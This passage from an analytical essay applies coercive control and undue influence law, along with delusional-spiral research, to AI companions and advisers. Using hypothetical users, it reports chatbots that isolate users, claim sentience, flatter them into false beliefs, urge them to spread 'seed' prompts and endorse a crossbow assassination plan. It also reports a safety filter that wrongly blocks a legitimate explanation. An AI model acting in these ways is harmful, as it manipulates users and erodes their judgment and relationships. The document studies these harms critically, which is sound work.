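| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 30.7% |
| Depending on the AI emotionally | 16 | 14.0% |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet some need | 5 | 4.4% |
| Having no need to talk to other people | 5 | 4.4% |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0.9% |
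| At least one observable harm | 12 | 10.5% |

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours are intended uses of companion apps. Telling a companion about one's life is no more a sign of lost freedom than telling a friend. The behaviours closest to isolation or an inability to leave were rare.

The harms also varied. Eight conversations contained negative emotions linked to the AI, six contained dependency, and two contained a loss of autonomy. One of the 12 people affected told Replika that his wife had cheated on him and was furious when it responded by asking his name. He was complaining about poor listening, which is almost the opposite of complaining about a controlling partner.

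Neither percentage is an estimate of how common coercive control is. The overreliance codes describe what users wrote, so a user could show several of these behaviours with a companion that had never discouraged them from anything. Most of the conversations may also have been too short for a pattern to develop. Among the 63 participants whose records had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but the median was only 0.1 days (under two and a half hours), because a few very long histories raised the average. To learn about relationships like Ben's, researchers would need many more long histories and would have to code the companion's replies as well as the user's.

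### Attachment, addiction and control

Some psychologists doubt that users are as attached to companions as these studies might suggest. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but they found that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also found that people's involvement varies widely.

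The review weakens arguments that treat heavy use as proof that someone can't stop. Eight months of daily conversation don't by themselves show that Ben is addicted, and a company shouldn't cut off devoted users on that assumption. But coercive control doesn't require a diagnosis of addiction. A wife whose husband reads her messages and drives away her friends isn't addicted to him, and her case doesn't depend on the kind of attachment she feels. An evaluator can describe what a companion does and what its user has lost without settling the psychologists' dispute. The review does matter for the element of dependency, where affectionate messages are weak evidence and a failed attempt to take a break would be much stronger.

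### Looking for a pattern in the replies

To apply these ideas to thousands of conversations, an evaluator has to turn them into labels. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen did this in *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) for a related problem, in which a person asks an AI agent for help manipulating someone else. Their labels include isolation, emotional manipulation and relationship exclusivity, and draw partly on Stark's work. They wrote 110 requests, half from imaginary manipulators, such as one who wanted to keep someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages, and half from people who needed help with a worrying relationship.

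The agent they tested ran on a small open model. According to an automated judge, it gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests, and a general instruction to be safe reduced this only to 60%. A filter built around the relationship labels reduced it to zero. This was nearly guaranteed, because the filter removed answers the same judge had flagged, but a second judge model also found no harmful help after filtering.

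The labels are harder to apply than these results suggest. The second judge put the rate without the filter at 36%, about half the first judge's figure. Three human annotators who labelled 60 of the answers agreed closely on which were refusals, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored only 0.49 on which answers gave harmful help. Many controlling messages look like ordinary relationship advice, so the annotators had to judge where an answer was leading.

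An imaginary user asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative by saying that nobody else understood them. The assistant explained the tactic, but a version of the filter that didn't know which users were manipulators mistakenly blocked the answer because it discussed exclusivity. If Ben became suspicious of his companion and asked another AI about it, a filter like this could block the explanation he needed.

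Nguyen and colleagues had more success with open language models tested without additional training, which detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily. The two behaviours they missed, having no need to talk to others and returning compulsively, are among the most relevant to coercive control. These two behaviours were also the rarest, with six examples in total, so the results are weak evidence that the models cannot detect them.

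Stark's emphasis on patterns suggests counting replies over time instead of trying to judge each one. Suppose that a decent companion sounds discouraging, through clumsy wording, in 5% of its replies to a user who mentions seeing friends. Someone who mentions friends 40 times would then receive about two such replies. If the replies are independent, the chance of eight or more is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{40-k} \approx 0.0007$$

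Eight mildly discouraging remarks in eight months are therefore good evidence of a tendency, although no single remark would justify an investigation. Among a million similar users, the same threshold would still wrongly flag about 700. The count is safer as a test of a product, because an evaluator can repeat the 40 conversations with simulated users and see whether the tendency recurs.

### The company behind the partner

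If a companion behaves like a controlling partner, it is unclear who is doing the controlling. The guidance treats the abuser's desire for power as central to the abuse, but a model may have no such desire. It might act possessively because its training text contains many possessive lovers, because the company rewarded it for keeping people talking, or because a user wrote the character that way. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character, based on a mentally ill person in a book the woman hadn't read. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, but users' accounts can show only what the companions did.

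Lange (2026) argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a companion's provider matters even if the companion behaves well. Lange thinks the norms of personal relationships assume three conditions. Each party's contributions must be their own, no outsider may be able to rewrite how either party behaves, and no outsider may be able to replace one of them while the relationship continues. A companion fails all three because its provider decides how it responds, can change this without its resistance, and can shut it down. Parents have much less power over a nanny. They can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but they can't rewrite her temperament, and if they dislike it they have to hire someone else.

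Providers have used this power. In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes Replika, removed sexually explicit role-play, and people who had talked to the same companion for months or years described it as cold or as a different person. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved after their companion's personality changed. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. A provider can also sell control of its companions. In December 2026, after going bankrupt, Character.AI announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction and would also receive adult users' data. If the court approves the sale, a company those users never chose will control their companions.

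Lange argues that it is wrong to encourage people to expect commitment from a partner whom an outsider can rewrite at will. Telling users about the arrangement doesn't remove the wrong, because they still can't hold the provider to account by talking to the companion. Lange regards this as a serious moral reason against such designs, but one that other considerations may outweigh.

A provider's power over a companion becomes part of coercive control over the user when the provider uses the person's attachment to restrict their choices, for example by making the companion act more wounded whenever they consider cancelling. Luka's update hurt people, but it didn't restrict whom they saw or how they spent their evenings, and a colder companion might even send some of them back to their friends. The power can also do good, since a provider needs it to stop companions from threatening suicide.

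The legal phrase "ought to know" helps decide who is responsible. No single user can tell whether their companion's jealousy is a fluke, but the provider has records of how it responds when thousands of users say goodbye or mention plans with friends. If those records show that the companion consistently discourages people from leaving or seeing others, a reasonable company would know what it was doing to some of its users. The provider would then be responsible for continuing, whether or not anyone had planned the behavior. A buyer who took over the system and the records would also take on that responsibility.

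### Why the standard catches Ben and misses Dev

Ben's companion isolates him, and an evaluator could establish this from the chat log without deciding whether human friendship is shallow. The isolation also helps explain his new belief that it is. Once he stopped seeing his friends, he had no more good evenings with them to count against the idea, and his loneliness seemed to confirm what the companion had told him. This is engineered conversion, because the process closed off the alternatives he needed to judge the idea fairly.

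Yet Ben would probably not count as a victim under section 76 as written, even if his companion were a person. He isn't afraid of it and is content with his life, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove serious alarm or distress. The guidance lists social isolation as an example of a serious effect, but the Act still requires fear, alarm or distress. His companion also doesn't track him, make rules or threaten him. The standard would cover Ben only if evaluators adapted it to treat isolation and obstacles to leaving as harmful even when the user doesn't mind them.

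That change makes false alarms more likely, since many contented people have few friends. Evaluators can limit false alarms by requiring evidence that the companion contributed to the isolation and that the user had relationships to lose. The man who joins a choir and drifts away from his old friends would then pass, because the singers never discouraged him from seeing anyone. Ana would pass easily, because she kept her friends and took breaks from her assistant whenever she wanted. A widower who had nobody to talk to before he installed a companion would pass unless the companion began to discourage him from meeting people.

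Dev's adviser does none of the things Stark describes. It doesn't object to his friends, check up on him or make him feel guilty when he logs off, and it would presumably help him find a human adviser if he asked. He depends on it for decisions about his pension and his father's care, but people depend on good accountants and doctors in the same way. A standard broad enough to cover his case would also count ordinary reliance on experts as abuse. Dev is free to consult anyone else but has never seen a reason to. If the adviser has wronged him, it did so through his trust in it, and a standard concerned with liberty doesn't cover that kind of wrong.

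## Undue influence as a standard for advisory AI

Under the doctrine of undue influence, which English judges have applied since at least the eighteenth century, a court can undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by abusing a relationship of trust or authority. The judge considers how the other party came to want the transaction. Nobody has to prove that that party was afraid, isolated or unhappy with the result, so the doctrine might cover an adviser like Dev's.

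Sometimes the claimant can prove threats or trickery. More often the influence took place in private and left little evidence, so courts developed a presumption, which works in four steps:

1. The claimant shows that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained power over them. With some relationships, such as doctor and patient, the court takes the influence for granted.
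2. The claimant shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because friendship, charity or other ordinary motives don't readily account for it.
3. The court may then infer undue influence unless the stronger party produces evidence against it.
4. The stronger party can rebut the inference by showing that the claimant acted freely and understood what they were doing. The usual evidence is that the claimant had independent advice beforehand.

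The modern English version comes from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, stressed that the presumption is only a way of handling evidence and that the claimant must still persuade the court in the end. He also defended the second step, because without it the law would treat every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect.

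An evaluator of AI has the same difficulty as courts in undue influence cases, since a transcript may not show why someone's values changed. The presumption of undue influence puts the burden of explaining on the party that knows more, which for an AI adviser is the provider.

### Miss Allcard's railway stock

The leading case on religious influence is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Allen (2022) recounts how a London clergyman introduced Miss Allcard, then 26, to an Anglican sisterhood in 1868. She joined, took a vow of poverty, and from 1871 gave its head, Miss Skinner, large sums of money and railway stock that she had inherited. Under the sisterhood's rules, members had to regard their superior's voice as the voice of God and could not seek outside advice without her consent. Miss Allcard left in 1879, became a Roman Catholic, and sued in 1885 to recover her gifts.

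The Court of Appeal found that nobody had deceived Miss Allcard or put any pressure on her beyond that of the vows and rules. Miss Skinner had kept nothing for herself. The presumption of undue influence still arose, and Miss Skinner couldn't rebut it because Miss Allcard had not been free to take independent advice. Ridge (2003) points out in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* that this lack of freedom was decisive even though Miss Allcard would probably have ignored such advice, which the trial judge thought she would have dismissed as a temptation of the devil.

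Miss Allcard still lost, because two of the three judges held that she had waited too long. She sued about six years after leaving the sisterhood. The third judge would have let her recover part of the property.

Under the approval test, Dev's contentment is weaker evidence than Miss Allcard's silence was, because she had six years away from the sisterhood in which to object and he has had no time away from his adviser.

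The judges also disagreed about which moment mattered. The trial judge emphasised that she had freely chosen the sisterhood and its rules, while the Court of Appeal considered her situation when she made the gifts. Allen prefers the second approach because influence can grow after someone freely enters a relationship. Dev freely chose an adviser to help with his pension, but that doesn't show how freely he later accepted its views on everything else.

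The doctrine also applies to ordinary kindness. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), a retired teacher in failing health gave £297,005 to a neighbour who shopped and cooked for him. He had repeatedly suggested a gift himself, and the trial judge found that he sincerely meant to make it. But the neighbour never told him how much it came to, that it was about 92% of his liquid assets, or that cashing in his investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside because he hadn't made it after "full, free and informed thought". A gift can therefore be set aside even if the giver sincerely wanted to make it and suggested it first.

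### The church that hid its name

In January 1979 two people approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop and invited him to dinner. They told him their group had no religious connection, and he went with them to a rural retreat, where another member repeated the denial. On his twelfth day of lectures and group discussions, he learned that the group was the Unification Church. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Deprogrammers hired by his parents later seized him and persuaded him to leave.

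Molko and another former member, Tracy Leal, sued. The church replied that they had learned its identity before they joined, and that this cured any deception. They answered that by then its indoctrination had left them unable to respond independently to what they learned. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California allowed their fraud claims and Molko's claim for the $6,000 to proceed. It didn't find the church liable or decide whether brainwashing exists. After later courts refused to hear experts on brainwashing, claimants would have found it hard to prove that indoctrination had this effect, but they didn't need to prove it to show that the group had lied about its identity.

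The majority contrasted Molko with a novice entering a monastery, who knows what kind of influence to expect. The same contrast applies to AI. Suppose Dev's provider had trained the adviser to promote a particular moral outlook but told him only in the eighth month. He would judge the news partly by values the adviser had taught him, so the disclosure would be less useful to him than it would have been at the start.

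An early disclosure can also be too obscure to help. Molko and Leal signed forms before going to the retreat, and the court left it to a jury to decide whether the forms had put them on notice about the church. A provider might similarly rely on terms of service that few users read. Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that companies that deploy AI advisers should owe their users fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty like a trustee's) within the scope of what the system in effect undertakes to do. Standard terms shouldn't let them escape these duties. This seems right, since a company shouldn't encourage trust in its product and then use the small print to deny responsibility for it.

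### Dev and California's four factors

California now has a more detailed definition of undue influence. The state's Probate Code had used the term without defining it, so Quinn, Goldman and colleagues studied the subject for a San Francisco court in *Undue Influence* (2010). According to Quinn and Heisler's presentation, also called *Undue Influence* (2019), the study found that legal writing and research on social services described similar features, and a new definition took effect in 2014.

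California's Welfare and Institutions Code § 15610.70 defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. Courts must consider four factors, and an unfair result alone doesn't prove undue influence.

| Factor | Examples in the law | Dev's case |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's vulnerability | Illness, distress, isolation, dependency | He depends on the adviser for most decisions, and had no view on many moral questions |
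| The influencer's apparent authority | Being a doctor, spiritual adviser or expert | He treats it as an expert on everything |
| The tactics used | Controlling information or contact with others; affection or intimidation; haste or secrecy | None are apparent, though it may have left out opposing views |
| The fairness of the result | Financial loss; departure from earlier intentions; a change out of keeping with the relationship | He has lost no money, but has taken a whole moral outlook from an adviser he consults on practical matters |

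The second factor is the clearest. An adviser that was right about Dev's pension may seem equally reliable about euthanasia, although competence with pensions is little evidence of wisdom about euthanasia. The law also directs courts to consider whether the influencer knew or should have known of the person's vulnerability. A provider can see how often Dev asks for guidance, even if he has never thought of himself as dependent.

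Dev's case is much weaker on the other two factors. His adviser used no haste, secrecy or intimidation, and on many questions Dev had no earlier intentions to depart from. He would probably fail to show undue influence under the Californian definition. Ben would have a stronger case, because his companion used affection and discouraged contact with his friends.

The English presumption leads to a different result for Dev. He trusts his adviser, and the change calls for an explanation, because people who trust a financial adviser don't usually adopt her views on euthanasia as well. The provider would then have to show that he had thought the questions through for himself. It couldn't do this from his transcripts, since he has never tested his new views against another source. This gives an evaluator a reason to investigate even though Dev has made no complaint, but it doesn't prove that the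 adviser wronged him.

### Whether a second AI can give independent advice

The obvious way for Dev to test his views is to ask someone else, and many people would ask another chatbot. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls adopted an older judge's description of an independent adviser as someone "free from any taint of the relationship" and with no interest that might affect the decision. The adviser must explain clearly what the person is about to do but needn't approve of it, so a wife can listen to a solicitor's warnings and still risk her home.

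Lord Nicholls required the solicitor to meet the wife without her husband, explain the risks and make clear that the choice was hers. But he let the same solicitor act for the husband too if there was no conflict of interest, partly to save money. Lawyers for the wives complained that such advice was often a charade. He also acknowledged that a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone's influence.

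By these standards, opening a new chat with the same model wouldn't give Dev independent advice, because the same company controls both conversations. A rival company has no stake in keeping him loyal to the first adviser, but its model may still have a similar outlook, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often on similar human preferences. Courts don't mind if two solicitors went to the same law school, because a wife needs an accurate account of the law and both should give the same one. Dev, however, needs to hear what his adviser left out, and a model with a similar outlook may leave out the same things.

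Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the adviser omits an important objection on 20 of 100 moral questions. A second AI that omits objections equally often, but independently of the first, would omit only four of those 20, so Dev would hear the other 16. If shared training made it omit 15 of the 20, he would hear only five. He might find the two systems' agreement equally reassuring in both cases. Evaluators could measure this overlap by counting how often both systems omit the same objections.

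Dev should also ask the second AI for arguments before telling it what he or his adviser thinks, because Yao and colleagues found that even models with no training on human preferences lean towards an answer that someone in the prompt has endorsed. A person who disagrees with him would often be a better choice than the second AI, though a friend who takes all her opinions from the same adviser wouldn't be independent either.

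### What the adviser gains

In most of these cases the stronger party received money or property, but Dev may pay only a subscription for his adviser. Lord Nicholls thought it ridiculous to presume undue influence whenever a client agrees to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees, and an ordinary subscription is similar. But the provider may also gain Dev's attention and loyalty, which are worth money to the provider. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, note that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between people, and that AI systems pursue purposes that people define. An evaluator should therefore look for benefits to the provider.

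Loyalty can reasonably count as a suspicious benefit when it results from the change in values rather than just from good service. If Dev renews his subscription because the adviser taught him that human advisers are too emotional to trust, the provider is profiting from a belief its own product produced. It would have earned his custom if he had renewed because the adviser sorted out his pension.

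Most of Dev's new opinions probably make no difference to the provider's income. An evaluator could separate them from opinions that do, such as views on relying on AI or regulating AI companies, and check whether the adviser argued less fairly when the provider had something to gain. Experimenters have given chatbots incentives that users couldn't see, so transcripts alone might not reveal every interest, and the provider would have to disclose any payments or training goals that favoured particular views.

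Having no selfish motive wouldn't clear the provider, as Miss Skinner's case shows. Ridge describes an Australian case, *Quek v Beggs*, in which a terminally ill woman gave most of her assets to her Baptist pastor. She was estranged from her children and relied almost entirely on him and his wife. He may well have shared her belief that God wanted her to make the gifts, and she never changed her mind. After she died, her children sued. Neither his sincerity nor her lasting approval was enough to rebut the presumption of undue influence, and the court set the gifts aside.

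### Convictions aren't property

The main objection to applying this doctrine to values is that it was made for property. A court can order the return of railway stock, but it can't restore Dev's earlier outlook. A gift also has a date and a size, whereas his views changed gradually. Trying to undo the change would be dangerous, too. In 1977 a California appeal court overturned orders that had put adult members of the Unification Church under their parents' legal control so that the parents could have them deprogrammed. The court reasoned that judges who tried to decide whether faith or coercion had caused a conversion would be judging the faith itself.

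The dissenting judge in *Molko* raised a similar concern in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, arguing that persuasion without physical force is lawful and that courts can't review a religious conversion. The majority avoided much of this difficulty because the former members were themselves suing over the church's deception, and nobody had to decide whether their faith had been real.

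Evaluators can avoid it by borrowing the presumption of undue influence without the legal remedy. If a provider can't explain a change like Dev's, it should have to disclose its interests and make its adviser present opposing views, while Dev keeps whatever opinions he likes. Existing law may also help when a change of values leads to an ordinary transaction. If Dev moved his pension into a fund the provider owned, for example, there would be a transfer that a court could undo. A gradual political change is much harder to address. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes significant legal gaps in four scenarios, including one in which a companion reinforces an ideology until its user becomes more intolerant.

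### The burden on honest advisers

Teachers, doctors and clergy often change people's values by earning their trust, and it would be insulting to make all of them prove their innocence. The doctrine's second step is meant to prevent this, but evaluators would need to decide which value changes call for an explanation. One reasonable trigger is a change that extends well beyond what the person sought help with, especially if the new views favour the adviser. Ana's change wouldn't qualify, because it concerned the question she had been arguing over. A student's adoption of a mentor's whole philosophy might, but the mentor could usually point to other teachers and books the student had consulted.

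The presumption can be hard to rebut once it arises. Allen reports that Australian supreme courts found undue influence in all six religious cases they had decided since 2000. People with weak claims may seldom sue, so this doesn't prove that the courts were unfair. But Allen warns that a court could take gifts away from a religious institution without properly showing that the institution had exploited anyone.

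Prejudice is another risk, since a vague doctrine lets people condemn relationships they already dislike. Many Victorians were deeply suspicious of sisterhoods, and American scholars have suspected courts of using the doctrine to protect families against other heirs. Horton and Weisbord (2024), in *The New Undue Influence*, found no meaningful link between the results of cases and the parties' relationship to the person who died, so courts no longer seem to do this. Evaluators of AI could check themselves for similar bias by reversing the moral views in a transcript and seeing whether their verdict changes.

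An AI provider can meet the burden more cheaply than most human advisers. Lord Nicholls worried about the cost of a separate solicitor for every wife, but a chatbot can offer opposing arguments and suggest other sources for almost nothing. Proving that each user thought freely might require the provider to keep and read years of private conversations. Evaluators could instead accept tests showing that the adviser regularly raises serious objections to its own moral views and encourages users to consult people who disagree. One of the judges in *Allcard* similarly considered whether the donor had a full and free opportunity to take outside advice, which a provider could offer Dev without reading what he wrote about his father.

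## Belief spirals that nobody designed

Chloe and her chatbot led each other, whereas in undue influence and coercive control a stronger party leads a weaker one. Each time the chatbot agreed with one of her suggestions, she made a bolder one. Journalists and researchers call this a delusional spiral, and some real ones have gone further than hers.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them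 but carried on. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 such cases.

In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychosis researcher Hamilton Morrin describes three frequent themes in these beliefs: a revelation about the nature of reality, a sentient or divine AI, and a romantic bond with it. But we can't tell from individual stories how much the chatbot contributed. Torres was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and people built delusions around radio and television long before chatbots.

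### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, and used a language model to apply them to every message. The model's labels matched human labels 78% of the time on the 560 messages that people also labelled.

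| Behaviour | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of its messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said, to signal understanding | 36.3% of its messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of its messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

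All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One user started by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character.

After messages that expressed romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues can't tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who are already absorbed write more of them.

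The study also has no comparison group. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their figures don't show how common spirals are. GPT-4o flattered many people who never became deluded, and praise might be nearly as frequent in their logs.

Newer models seem to do better, though not reliably. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) quotes research assistants who saw GPT-4o claim to be conscious in test conversations and GPT-5 sometimes calm the user down. But one GPT-5 reply redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had been through spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of spirals.

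### Spiral personas

Some users feel called to spread what they have learned. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot characters that claim to have woken up, return constantly to the image of a spiral, and urge their users to act on their behalf. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found almost no examples from before January 2025. Cases surged around the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. These users posted manifestos the chatbot had written and campaigned for AI rights. They also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which record one character in enough detail for users to revive it on another model.

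Lopez followed this up in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026). About 30% of the cases involved a project of this kind. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it within days. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting about spirals.

This is good evidence that many people began posting the same sort of thing at about the same time. We can't infer much from it about how often this happened to GPT-4o users, because Lopez looked for people who were already posting. It is also unclear how much of the urging came from the characters. Lopez found only a few transcripts, and acknowledges that users often wanted to bring out such a character and show it off.

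Lopez calls these relationships parasitic when they harm the user, for example by reinforcing false beliefs. One reader objected that the comparison to parasites leaves out what users believe. Describing Christianity as an infectious text that makes its hosts put up large buildings would miss that Christians think it is true. Similarly, a person who believes that a sentient being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Lopez replied that many users also acted from a sense of self-importance that the AI had encouraged, and that a parasite with a willing host is still a parasite.

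The reader's point matters more for judging Chloe. If she had good grounds for thinking an AI was a captive, her campaign might be admirable. An evaluator therefore has to find out how she came to believe it and how good her grounds were.

### How agreement builds on itself

Dohnány and colleagues call the basic mechanism bidirectional belief amplification. The user offers an idea, the chatbot confirms it, and the user becomes more certain and states it more strongly. That stronger statement pushes the chatbot's next reply further in the same direction, because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. In 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, one copy of a small OpenAI model played the user and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But the simulations involved no real people, and in some of them the researchers had instructed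 the chatbot to reinforce paranoia.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real conversations. They also used logs from 19 users, apparently almost the same users as in the other study, so the two studies aren't independent. They estimated how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raised the chance of later ones from either, and how quickly the effect faded. The table gives the strength of each effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

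| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The chatbots took up a user's delusional idea at once, but the user's influence on their replies faded quickly. The delusions persisted mainly because the chatbots stayed consistent with their own earlier replies, which on average roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion. A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs much worse, so the chatbots probably influenced users as well as echoing them.

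Mehta and colleagues caution that their method shows which messages predict others, not whether one caused another. Some of the persistence may come from the topic, since a conversation about a secret discovery tends to stay on it. An experiment could settle this, but it would be unethical to draw people into long delusional episodes to run one.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) describes users who drift towards strange convictions over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. They may sleep badly, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot, even if none of its replies looks unsafe. Chatbots can also become less reliable as a conversation goes on. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, which had behaved inappropriately late in a long session with the journalist Kevin Roose. Morrin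 and colleagues recommend tracking how certain a person becomes and whether they will still consider counterevidence.

Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that people in such cases hallucinate with an AI, and that it is too simple to say the AI feeds them errors. The argument builds on the theory that thinking can extend across people and tools. A man with memory loss may use a notebook as part of his memory, and a long-married couple may reconstruct a past event together, each adding details. A chatbot can play the role of both the notebook and the spouse. It stores and develops ideas, and because it answers like another person, it can make a belief feel shared and therefore more real.

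Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who spent weeks in December 2021 telling his Replika companion that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It assured him that he was well trained and that the plan was viable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

Osler's account fits Chloe, whose story neither she nor the chatbot would have produced alone. But Ana also worked out her view of meat with her assistant, and nothing went wrong. So the fault must lie in what Chloe's chatbot contributed, not in thinking jointly with a machine.

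### What ten agreements are worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that she has made an important discovery, and she asks a chatbot about it. She assumes that it agrees with true claims 90% of the time and with false ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, each agreement multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Her odds start at 1 to 99, so after $n$ agreements they are

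$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^n$$

Five agreements raise the probability to about 71%, and ten raise it to 99.8%. Her calculation is correct, and she would be right to feel almost certain if her assumptions were true.

Suppose the chatbot actually agrees with 90% of claims, whether they are true or false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so after ten agreements the probability is still 1%. If the chatbot agreed with 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, ten agreements should raise the probability to about 3%.

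She may also be counting the same evidence several times. The formula treats each agreement as an independent opinion, but Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots tend to stick to what they have already endorsed. If the last nine agreements only repeated the first, all ten should count as one, and the probability should rise to about 3%, even if the first answer was as reliable as she thought.

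Her assumptions are understandable if the chatbot has been right about her office work for months. But as with Dev's adviser and his pension, a good record on one subject is little evidence of reliability on another.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra and colleagues worked out a fuller version of this problem, in which the user can change her mind and the chatbot flatters her only some of the time. Each round of conversation has four steps:

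1. The user is considering a true claim and its opposite, and starts at 50% for each. She voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the view she just voiced, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
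4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report either multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She reaches 99% confidence in the false claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$.

Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, because the evidence only occasionally misleads someone that badly. They were significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic in just 10% of rounds, and when it was sycophantic in every round, half of the users ended up certain of the false claim. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, without trying to please the user, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so the extra harm came from the feedback between what the user said and what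 she heard back. The sycophantic chatbot did not aim to convince her of either claim, and in other runs it made her just as certain of the true one.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the chatbot could report only true evidence, but it could choose which piece to mention. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because carefully chosen facts can support a false belief. In the second, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to infer from its replies how often it flattered her. Spirals became much rarer, but remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the flattery was so frequent that she usually noticed it and stopped relying on the chatbot.

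Unexpectedly, a user who knew about sycophancy was more likely to spiral with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Fact-checking a chatbot's replies and warning its users are both worthwhile, but even together they don't make its agreement evidence that a user is right.

The model is less convincing about how outlandish beliefs begin. A user who gave such a belief a 1% probability would at first voice it in about one round in a hundred, and in the other 99 a sycophantic chatbot would agree with her disbelief. Real users probably return to a strange idea because it excites them, long before they think it likely, so the chatbot's agreement can accumulate in favor of the idea from the start.

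### Whether the source responds to the truth

In this kind of spiral, the user is reasoning and nobody intends the result, and no single reply has to be a trick. The problem is that the chatbot's agreement doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Another possible marker is therefore how much more often a chatbot agrees with true claims than with false ones when the user is equally enthusiastic about both. An evaluator can measure this without knowing the user's state of mind or the company's motives.

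The measurement has to cover the subject in question, and is easiest where someone can look up the answer, as with the false beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found among Claude users. For values, an evaluator would instead have to check whether the chatbot distinguishes good arguments for a moral view from bad arguments for the same view.

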